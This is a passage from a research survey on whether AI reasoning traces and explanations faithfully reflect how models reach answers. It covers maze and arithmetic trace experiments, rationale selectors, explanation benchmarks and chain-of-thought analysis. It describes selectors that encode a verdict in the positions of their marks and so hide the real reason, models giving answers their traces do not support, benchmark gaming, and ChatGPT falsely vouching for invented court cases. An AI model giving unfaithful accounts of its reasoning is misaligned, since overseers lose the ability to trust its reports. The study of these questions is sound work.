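Much of this research uses A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm from 1968 that finds shortest paths. It keeps an open list of places it has reached but not yet explored from, and a closed list of places it has finished with. For each place n it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the steps still to go. On a grid, the usual estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between n and the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the place with the lowest f, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal. The estimate is never too high, so the path is always one of the shortest.

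Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, write a run of A* as text with two kinds of line. A "create" line adds a cell to the open list, and a "close" line moves it to the closed list. The first two numbers are the cell's coordinates, and the numbers marked with a c are g and h. Their example is a maze of three by three cells with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0):

| Line | f | What A* does |
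|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | 3 | Puts the start on the open list |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | 3 | Explores from the start and finds one free neighbour |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | 3 | Adds that neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | 3 | Explores from it and finds two free neighbours |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | 3 | Adds the first |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | 3 | Adds the second |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | 3 | Explores from the first |
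| create 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | Adds the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | Closes the goal and stops |

The path is (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). The cell (1, 1) is still on the open list at the end. It had the same f value as (0, 0), and the log does not include the rule that made A* explore (0, 0) first.

### Models trained on search logs

Lehnert and colleagues at Meta trained transformers from scratch on texts that each contained a maze, a log of A*'s search and the shortest path. Other models were trained on only the maze and the path. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the models trained on logs did far better, although their outputs were about ten times as long. On more than 90% of the test mazes, these models reproduced a log thousands of tokens long without a single wrong token.

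The researchers then tried to shorten the traces, using Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. They had a model write 32 traces for each training puzzle and retrained it on the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution. After three rounds the model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of new puzzles optimally, and its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. Lehnert and colleagues regard this as a more efficient search. But the shortened text is no longer a log of A*, and the model's activations determine which steps it skips, so the text alone does not show how much work the model saved.

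In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained language models to play the number game Countdown. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The search text works through 30 operations before it reaches 30 − 12 = 18, where 30 is 74 − 44 and 12 is 36 − 24. A model trained on such texts solved 51% of new puzzles, even though only 57% of the texts reached a solution. A model trained on direct solutions solved 26%.

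Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left the search's guiding estimates and discarded options out of the text. In the example, the first step lists five of up to 24 possible operations, and a reader cannot tell why the search kept those five. The trained model also made about two arithmetic errors per trace, which a working program's log would not contain. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) translated A* traces for logical deduction into ordinary language to train existing language models on them.

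### Checking every line

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a correct answer from such a model comes with a correct trace. They took the design of a language model with 0.5 billion weights and reduced its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million weights. They then trained models of this design from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. One model learned from mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have corridors and no loops. Another learned from Searchformer-style mazes, which can have loops and have walls in a random 30% to 50% of their cells. The test mazes included both kinds and three others: Kruskal and depth-first mazes, which have no loops, and "drunkard's walk" mazes, which resemble caves.

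A checking program read each trace and carried out the trace's operations on its own open and closed lists. It rejected a trace if a line was malformed, entered a wall, added a cell that was not next to the last one closed, or closed a cell that was not on the open list. It also rejected traces that never closed the goal or led to a different path from the one the model gave. The standard is strict in that one error in thousands of tokens fails a trace, but lenient in that the program did not check that the model always closed the cell with the lowest f.

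A trace's validity does not show whether it is faithful. A model could work out the path in its activations and write a valid A* trace that played no part in finding it. It could also make a mistake in its search, record that mistake faithfully and still reach the right path.

The table shows the share of mazes solved and, for models trained on correct traces, the share of those solutions that came with a valid trace. "Swapped" models were trained on traces from other mazes.

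| Trained on | Tested on | Solved, correct traces | Valid trace when solved | Solved, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 79.9% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| Wilson | Kruskal | 83.2% | 97.2% | 85.0% |
| Wilson | Depth-first | 54.0% | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Wilson | Drunkard's walk | 0.0% | – | 11.7% |
| Wilson | Searchformer-style | 0.0% | – | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style | Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
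| Searchformer-style | Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| Searchformer-style | Depth-first | 19.9% | 85.4% | 29.0% |
| Searchformer-style | Drunkard's walk | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Searchformer-style | Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |

Nearly every solution the Wilson model gave on Wilson mazes had a valid trace, so Valmeekam and colleagues' description of "a pronounced lack of correlation" between right answers and valid traces is too strong for that case. Validity also does not simply fall as mazes become less familiar, since the Searchformer-style model's traces were valid least often on the kind of maze it was trained on.

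Difficulty had a clearer effect. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* logs were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. It solved 16.2% of mazes with logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces.

Malformed lines were the most common fault when the researchers included failed attempts. But in 8.2% of the Wilson model's attempts and 6.7% of the other model's, the trace was valid under A*'s rules and the model still gave a different path from the one the trace led to. In those cases, the model did not get its answer by following its trace to the end.

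### Traces from the wrong maze

The swapped training sets paired each maze and its own solution with A*'s log from a different maze. Nothing in this training teaches a model to write a relevant trace, and none of the swapped models wrote a valid one. Yet the swapped model solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes, while a model trained on solutions without traces solved 10.0%. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the Searchformer-style experiment with different random starting weights, the swapped model again beat the one trained on correct traces on all five kinds of maze.

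In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, mixing the two kinds of trace gave lower accuracy than using either alone. Models with a quarter, half and three quarters of their traces swapped solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of Wilson mazes, respectively. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy depends more on whether the traces are consistent than on whether they are correct.

A swapped model's trace describes a search through a maze that the model was not asked to solve. The model found the right path by some computation that the trace does not describe. This is strong evidence that a trace can help a model without explaining its answer. Models trained on correct traces may solve mazes differently, so this doesn't show that they ignore what they write. To test whether they do, researchers would have to alter lines in one such model's trace and see whether its path changes.

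### Rewards for right answers, and the length of traces

Developers of reasoning models commonly use reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Valmeekam and colleagues applied one such method, GRPO, to their maze models. The model makes several attempts at each problem. Each attempt is scored on its final answer, not its trace, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

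| Model, tested on its own kind of maze | Solved before | Solved after | Valid when solved, before | Valid when solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

After training on answers alone, the Searchformer-style model with correct traces solved many more mazes, but the share of all mazes with both a right answer and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%. The Wilson model's traces did not get worse, so this kind of training does not always have that effect.

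The length of a trace can be almost unrelated to the difficulty of the problem, though people often take a long trace as a sign that a model is thinking harder. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) compared the length of traces from a model trained on Wilson mazes with the length of A*'s log. The rank correlation was 0.98 on Wilson mazes and 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. They also gave the model 100 grids with no walls. It solved five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

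These are mostly failed attempts, which makes the result less surprising. The Wilson model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes, and a model that is failing at a problem may write almost anything. Still, a reader who sees only a very long trace cannot tell whether the problem is hard or merely unlike the training data.

### A larger model and a different task

Valmeekam and colleagues took a first step toward testing how much of this applies to bigger models that write prose. They started with Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that had already learned from ordinary text, and trained it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with A*'s steps written as English sentences.

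| Tested on | Solved, no traces | Solved, correct traces | Solved, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

The researchers call these results largely consistent with those of the small models, but the main surprise did not recur. Swapped traces no longer help compared with no traces, and correct traces help a great deal on depth-first mazes. All the solutions in the first two rows of the correct-trace column also had valid traces, compared with only about a third of the solutions on the cave-like mazes. The researchers suspect that Qwen had met maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format, which would explain why it did so well without traces.

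In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) moved from mazes to school arithmetic. They used a word-problem generator that records which quantities each solution step needs, so a program can check the steps. They trained models with 124 million weights on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. A model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time.

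| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |

Here swapped traces are slightly worse than none, so the content of the trace clearly matters. This is probably because each sum needs the result of an earlier one. A model that doesn't write those results down has to work through the whole chain before it writes its one-number answer, whereas the answer to a maze is a path that the model writes cell by cell. But useful content need not be readable. Scrambling the tokens in the opening sentences did not reduce accuracy, although none of the resulting traces passed the check.

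Even with correct training traces, the share of right answers that had an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had no errors of grammar or arithmetic, but usually used the wrong quantity in a step. In one problem, the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A model that added the manatees instead of the glands would still get the right total, and a reader who checked only the sums would not notice the mistake.

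Together, the experiments indicate that a right answer is weak evidence that the written steps are right, and weaker still on problems harder than those in training. Irrelevant steps have so far worked as well as relevant ones in small maze models, but not in the arithmetic models or the larger maze model. Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating directly from their models to the most advanced ones.

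### The dispute over "thinking"

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a co-author of the maze and arithmetic studies, argues with Valmeekam and other colleagues (2026), in *Position*, that researchers should stop describing the text before an answer as reasoning or thinking. In reinforcement learning of the kind used for DeepSeek's model R1, the reward depends on the answer and not on that text. If the text makes sense to people, this may be because the training data contained human reasoning that sounded similar. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the text helps the model and may sometimes be meaningful, but they object to users relying on it and recommend checking the answer instead.

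They also offer a tentative account of why the text helps. For a task T, there may be some added text PA for which

P(correct answer given T + PA) > P(correct answer given T)

and training may teach the model to write such additions for itself. Nothing in this condition requires PA to be readable. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

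R1 sometimes writes "aha" partway through a problem. A person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden change of mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that R1 has no such internal state, and that the next pass differs only in having one more token to read. This is a good reason not to assume that the word reports a change of mind. But the pass that produced "aha" had its own activations, which might have represented a newly found error, and only examining them could show whether they did.

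Kambhampati and colleagues cite their work on question answering with larger models, from the Llama and Qwen families. Models trained on correct steps often gave right answers with wrong steps, and training on wrong steps produced even better answers. Question answering is closer to everyday use than a maze, but the researchers still wrote the training traces to a fixed plan, while a reasoning model develops its own style under reinforcement learning.

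Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, dismisses much of the critical research. Apple's researchers had reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that these results were "wrong" and attributed the collapse to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, adding that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". Bubeck also said that the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, reasons as a human would and that anyone can read its chain of thought.

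Bubeck's remark about GPT-5.5 was a response to a claim about what models can solve, and Kambhampati does not dispute that they solve hard problems. Better accuracy does not show whether the text before an answer explains that answer. In the Searchformer-style experiment, accuracy rose by 33 percentage points while the share of solutions with valid traces nearly halved. However, a small model's failures on 30-by-30 mazes are poor evidence about the traces of a model that can do research mathematics.

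The chain of thought that Bubeck points to can't settle the question either. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI published a summary of it, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. Outside researchers would need the raw text to test the question, as well as problems that differ from the training data and have steps a program can check.

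Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism. These are instructions that a model working as an agent sends to other programs, which return results to it. A tool call has to be usable by the program that receives it, and its effects may be irreversible. Each line in a record of these calls therefore corresponds to something that happened, though it need not contain the model's reason for making the call.

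## Rationales selected from the input or written for a reader

A rationale is meant to give the reasons for an agent's actions, which a log of those actions can leave out. Developers get rationales in three ways. They can build a model that selects a passage from its input and must make its prediction from that passage alone. They can train a model to write explanations like those that people have written or spoken. Or they can ask a language model for its reasons after it has answered. These methods differ in how closely they connect the rationale to the model's computation, and the connection is weakest for the rationales that read most naturally.

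### Predicting from a selected passage

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a model into two networks. A selector reads the whole text and marks some of its words. A predictor then receives only the marked words and makes the prediction. The researchers trained the two networks together on beer reviews whose writers had also rated the beer's look, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth). Nobody told the selector which words were the right ones. Training had it try out different selections and favour those with a low cost:

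cost = (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a point where a selected word is next to an unselected one. The first term favours passages that let the predictor rate correctly, the second keeps them short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. In an example with five stars for look, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

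In 994 reviews where people had marked what each sentence was about, 96.3% of the words selected for look came from sentences about look. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Picking the words with the highest attention weights in an ordinary network gave 80.6% for look, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate. These percentages measure plausibility, because they compare the selected words with what people consider relevant.

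The case for calling a selected passage faithful is that the predictor never receives the words outside it, so they cannot affect the predictor. A heatmap lacks this guarantee, since its dim regions may still have influenced the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets for testing rationales, therefore treats selected passages as inherently faithful and scores them only for agreement with people.

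But the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector has read everything, and the rationale contains no information about why it picked these words.

### How a selector can hide the real reason

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two ways this can go wrong. In the first, the networks use a code. The selector could classify a review itself, then mark words near the start if it is positive and near the end if it is negative. The predictor would then need only the position of the marks, even though a reader would look for the explanation in the words.

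Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the marks contain such information by training another network on their positions alone. For film reviews, this network predicted the verdict of a model of Lei's type 69.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a design that trains the selector and the predictor separately, its accuracy was 54.2%. The pattern of marks therefore contains information about the verdict, though this does not prove that the predictor uses it.

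A selector can also reach a verdict based on one word and pass a different word to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the reviewer was disappointed by its short length. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned from human examples that people don't give such words as reasons. It could reach a negative verdict because of "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". The predictor would then base its verdict on "disappointed", and a reader would see an innocent mistake, although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the verdict positive.

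Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give a case from a trained model, which they admit to having hand-picked: the whole rationale for a positive verdict on a beer's look was a full stop. Full stops are no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, but a selector can create a connection by how it selects:

P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = P(positive)

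P(positive | the selector picks a full stop) > P(positive)

Once the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", training encourages the selector to keep sending full stops for positive reviews.

Liu and colleagues also had a selector pick a random 10% of each review, and trained a predictor on these fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little information about the verdict. The first predictor did not match its 95% on new reviews, so it may have memorised the fragments, which makes this weaker evidence about what happens in a normal model.

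A more direct test used a second selector, trained to find a passage in each review that would make the predictor give the wrong verdict. It succeeded very often against a standard model, though some of these passages may have been genuine criticism in a mixed review rather than meaningless patterns. When Liu and colleagues trained the predictor to treat such passages as uninformative, the second selector's success rate fell to around 50%, and the normal rationales overlapped more with the passages people had marked.

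*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes another remedy, a third network trained to predict the label from the words left out of the rationale. Training penalises the selector if this network succeeds, so the selector has to put nearly all the useful words into the rationale. A rationale containing only a full stop would be penalised, because the third network could still predict the label from the remaining words.

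Jacovi and Goldberg prefer the reverse order, in which the predictor first reads the full text and decides. The selector then looks for a passage that supports the decision, and the program checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from the passage alone. This guarantees less, since the passage may omit text that affected the decision. But the selector can no longer influence the decision, and readers can correctly take the passage as supporting evidence.

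### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

When a model reads the full text, researchers have to measure how much it depended on a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues use two scores. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for text x, and r is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model reads a film review and predicts "positive":

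| Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.90 |
| Review without the rationale | 0.35 |
| Rationale alone | 0.80 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence when the rationale is removed. Despite the name, it should also have low sufficiency, because that score measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the rationale.

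A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. If the review contained a second, equally enthusiastic sentence, deleting the rationale might lower the probability only to 0.88. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, while sufficiency would still be 0.10. The rationale would be enough for the prediction, but the second sentence would support it too.

Heatmap methods score every word instead of selecting a passage. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues treat the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and average the results. The table gives their figures for film reviews. The first column measures how well each method ranks the words that people marked as evidence.

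| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention's highlights agreed best with people's, but LIME did best on both measures of faithfulness. Someone who chose a method by how sensible its highlights looked would have picked a less faithful one.

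The two scores share a weakness with the deletion tests for images, because a review with words removed is unlike the texts the model learned from. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a developer can exploit this by adding a program that detects cut-up texts and changes the model's confidence only on those. In a task about medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen rationales from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's performance on the task. The scores can still help compare explanation methods on a single model that nobody has tampered with, but they are poor evidence when a developer has tuned the model to do well on them.

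### Explanations learned from people

A selected passage can only repeat the input. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations in full sentences to a standard dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Over 6,000 annotators highlighted the decisive words in each pair they were given, then wrote an explanation that used them. One explained that "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a sentence about an adult walking away empty-handed because someone who holds a stick is using their hands.

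Camburu and colleagues trained networks to produce a label and an explanation in two orders. One design chooses a label and then writes an explanation for it. The other writes an explanation first, and a separate network chooses the label from the explanation alone. The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. For the design that labels first, they counted only the 80 pairs it had labeled correctly.

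| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The difference between the designs is not entirely due to whether the label or the explanation comes first. About half of the gain came from adding attention, and the researchers had tuned the label-first network for accurate labels rather than good explanations.

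A correct explanation may not be faithful. It has to give a valid reason why one sentence contradicts the other, but a network could write one after choosing the label by a shortcut, such as relying on words like "nobody" and "sleeping" that appear mostly in contradictions. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right but could correctly explain only about 7, so correct explanations are at least much harder to produce by shortcut than correct labels.

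In the explanation-first design, the label depends on the explanation, as a prediction depends on a selected passage. But the network that generates the explanation takes both sentences as input and may in effect have already determined the label. A network could recover the label from human explanations alone 96.83% of the time, partly because people word their explanations differently for each label. The wording of an explanation could therefore convey a label that the generating network determined for a reason other than the one stated.

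Networks trained in this way can also contradict themselves. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for inputs that would make such a network give incompatible explanations, such as that an image contains a dog and that the same image contains no dog. They found a significant number. Camburu points out in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that such a contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful, because the network may have made its two decisions on incompatible grounds and reported both accurately.

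### A frog that explains its moves

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. Sixty people played a version that paused after every move so that they could say aloud why they had made it, which yielded more than 2,000 moves with explanations. A network then learned to translate the layout of the board, the frog's position, the number of lives left and the latest move into a sentence. For a move to the left, it produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

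The game-playing agent chooses moves using learned estimates of how well each will turn out. The network that writes the sentences doesn't receive those estimates. It learns what a person would say after making a given move on a given board, so it would write the same sentence whether the agent chose the move for a good reason, for a bad one or at random.

Ehsan and colleagues had 128 people rate rationales for five moves made by human players. People rated the generated rationales well above sentences picked at random from the players' explanations, including on whether the rationale helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. But no agent had made these moves, so the ratings cannot be evidence that the rationales give insight into an agent.

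A second experiment compared two versions of the network. One was given only the seven-by-seven area around the frog, which is all an agent needs to learn the game. The other was given the whole board and wrote longer rationales that mentioned plans and distant logs. When people were asked which version's rationales gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 chose the whole-board version and 15 chose the local one. An agent with the limited view could not have considered those distant logs, so the more popular rationales could mention things that played no part in its decision.

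This is consistent with the researchers' aim, which was to produce explanations that are quick and easy for non-experts to follow. *Rationalization*, an earlier paper by Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), states that a rationalization need not accurately reflect how the system decided, and recommends other methods where accuracy matters. In that paper's test, 69% to 80% of the generated sentences matched the rule for what a player would say in the situation, compared with 17% to 20% for a baseline that always used the most common rule. These figures measure accuracy about the game and provide no evidence about the agent.

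### Asking a language model why

A language model can misdescribe how it reached an answer even though, unlike in the Frogger system, the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. In the addition example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, but the network had combined a rough total near 92 with a last digit of 5. The rough total alone left several candidates in the nineties, and the last digit alone left every number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

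The school method and the network's procedure share the last digit but get the 9 differently. The school method needs the carried 1 to get the 9, so it has to add the ones first. The network got the 9 from a rough estimate of the whole sum, made in parallel.

The researchers could tell this only because they had traced the activations. The conversation could not have revealed it, since both procedures give 95. Even a wrong answer might not have distinguished them, because a pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so would a network whose rough estimate was 87.

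### Can such an explanation ever describe the mechanism?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that models are unable in principle to explain their own answers. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts likely tokens, as it did for the answer. An explanation of how the model produced the answer would have to draw on the weights, activations or training data behind it, and it cannot reflect these if the model has no access to them while writing. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, but it does not make the explanation better grounded. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they appear to describe.

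The argument depends on the claim about access, which is too strong when applied to activations. As long as the question and answer remain in the conversation, each attention layer of a transformer uses activations from those earlier positions whenever the model writes a new token, including activations that led to the answer. In the addition example, information about the rough estimate could in principle have reached the explanation.

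Even if information about its internal state is available to a model, the model may not use it when explaining itself. Ordinary training rewards explanations that resemble those in the training text or that people like, and a description of carrying the 1 meets both criteria. An explanation can also be right without drawing on the internal state. Claude's rationale in the preeclampsia case named the diagnosis that the researchers had found inside the network, but any medical textbook would give the same reasoning. So Sarkar is right that asking a model for its reasons doesn't guarantee a true account, but has not shown that a true account is impossible.

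Experiments that train models to report on themselves also provide evidence that accurate self-report is possible. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues used existing interpretability methods to find out what a model's internal features represented, how changes to its activations affected its output, and which words in the input had influenced it. They then trained language models on tens of thousands of these findings, written as text. The trained models could describe new cases with some accuracy, and a model was generally better at describing its own computations than another model was, even a more capable one. This suggests that the self-descriptions were more than plausible text, which a more capable model should have been better at producing.

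This ability is much narrower than answering any "why" question. The training answers came from other interpretability methods, so a model can learn those methods' mistakes along with their findings. A chatbot without this training may not have the ability at all.

Sarkar is most convincing on the practical danger. In 2023, New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. The lawyer was asking about the world rather than the model's computation, but made a similar mistake by treating a second output of the same kind as a check on the first.

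Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked for its reasons should warn that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. These arguments can be useful even if they have nothing to do with how the model produced the answer. For example, someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and a model can explain that even if it cannot explain how it produced the formula.

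### Changing the evidence that an explanation cites

Researchers can test a written rationale without access to activations, by changing the input. In tests on text in 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues inserted words that changed a model's prediction and checked whether its explanation mentioned them. They also built new inputs from the reasons in an explanation and checked whether these led to the same prediction.

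Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, extended the approach to models that read images and text. The test has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question about a picture, then ask it to explain its answer.
2. Have a language model list up to two visible things that the explanation relies on.
3. Have an image editor change one of them and leave the rest of the picture alone.
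4. Check automatically that the change is mostly confined to the right area, and discard the edit if it is not.
5. Ask the original question again, and have a language model judge whether the new answer and the new explanation both fit the edited picture.

In one example, a model justified its answer about a racket by citing the strings. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's. The model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

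The answer does not always have to change. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still recognise the car when the headlights are removed, but it fails the test if its rationale still cites them.

Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 picture-question pairs: 160 everyday scenes, 80 driving scenes and 60 problems about where objects are in space. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave both a fitting answer and a fitting explanation 60% of the time, and the others did so between 44% and 57% of the time. The spatial problems were the hardest, and Gemini managed both on only 43% of them. After the first edit, Gemini's answers fit the picture in 71% of cases and its explanations in 61%, so it sometimes corrected an answer but still cited evidence that was no longer there. Newer models may well do better.

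The automatic judge seems reasonably reliable. Two people and the judge scored the same 100 edits. The people agreed with each other on 88, and the judge agreed with them on 83 of those. However, the exact scores depend on which model is the judge. When GPT-5.2 replaced a Qwen model as judge, with the same image editor, Gemini's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

A failed test shows a problem with how the model connects its words to the picture, but it doesn't always identify the cause. The model may never have relied on the strings and mentioned them only because rackets usually have them. Or it may have relied on them in the original picture and then misread the edited one, in which case the first explanation could have been faithful.

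Passing the test is even weaker evidence. Ding and colleagues say it means only that the edits they tried revealed no inconsistency. Claude's account of its addition would probably pass such a test. If a user changed 36 to 37, Claude could answer 96 and say it carried the 1 from 7 plus 9, which fits the new sum, even though the network had again combined a rough total with a last digit.

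## Chains of thought as explanations

A chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the input that produces it, unlike Claude's account of carrying the 1. The text can therefore hold results that the model needs later, which makes it a better candidate for explaining the answer than a justification written afterwards. But, as in the maze experiments, a text can help a model without describing how the model reached its answer.

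### Text as stored state

*State over Tokens* explains the difference with an analogy. A person has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave most of their mental work unwritten.

A language model works under a similar constraint. If S(0) is the user's input and M is one run of the network, then

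S(k+1) = S(k) + M(S(k))

where the plus sign means adding the new token to the end of the text. Programs usually keep activations from earlier runs to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the tokens. Only the text carries anything new from one run to the next. On this view, a chain of thought is the state of an unfinished computation, stored in words. It has to contain what the next step needs, which may be much less than what happened in the last one.

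The paper's example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program multiplies pairs of earlier numbers and adds the products, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. It needs the whole list of earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't contain the multiplications. Another program could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 from each number it reads, so its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This program would work equally well, but its list would mislead anyone who read the numbers as the Catalan numbers themselves.

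These programs show that a text can be useful even if it is incomplete or written in a private code. They are not evidence that reasoning models use such codes. A model that learned from ordinary English may use most words in roughly their ordinary sense, but researchers can only find out by experiment.

### Filler tokens

In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, as Quanta Magazine reports. On some tasks, the dots preserve much of the gain from the extra tokens, according to Wang (2026) in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*. Dots can help because each extra token gives the network another set of activations to compute with before it answers.

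This supports the view that a text can improve an answer without explaining it. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that the tokens store the state, because a row of identical dots contains no information about the problem. Any intermediate results must be in the activations at the dots' positions.

Wang separates three possible reasons a chain of thought improves an answer: the meaning of the text, the path of the hidden activations, and the additional computation. Most experiments change all three at once. Replacing words with dots removes the meaning and keeps much of the computation, so it can show that meaning is sometimes unnecessary, but not that meaning has no effect when it is present. To test that, researchers would have to change what a step means, keep the amount of computation the same and see whether the answer changes. Wang concludes that researchers should study the hidden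 activations by default, except in systems that force the answer to depend on the text, for instance by passing the written steps to a separate solver.

### Hints that the text does not mention

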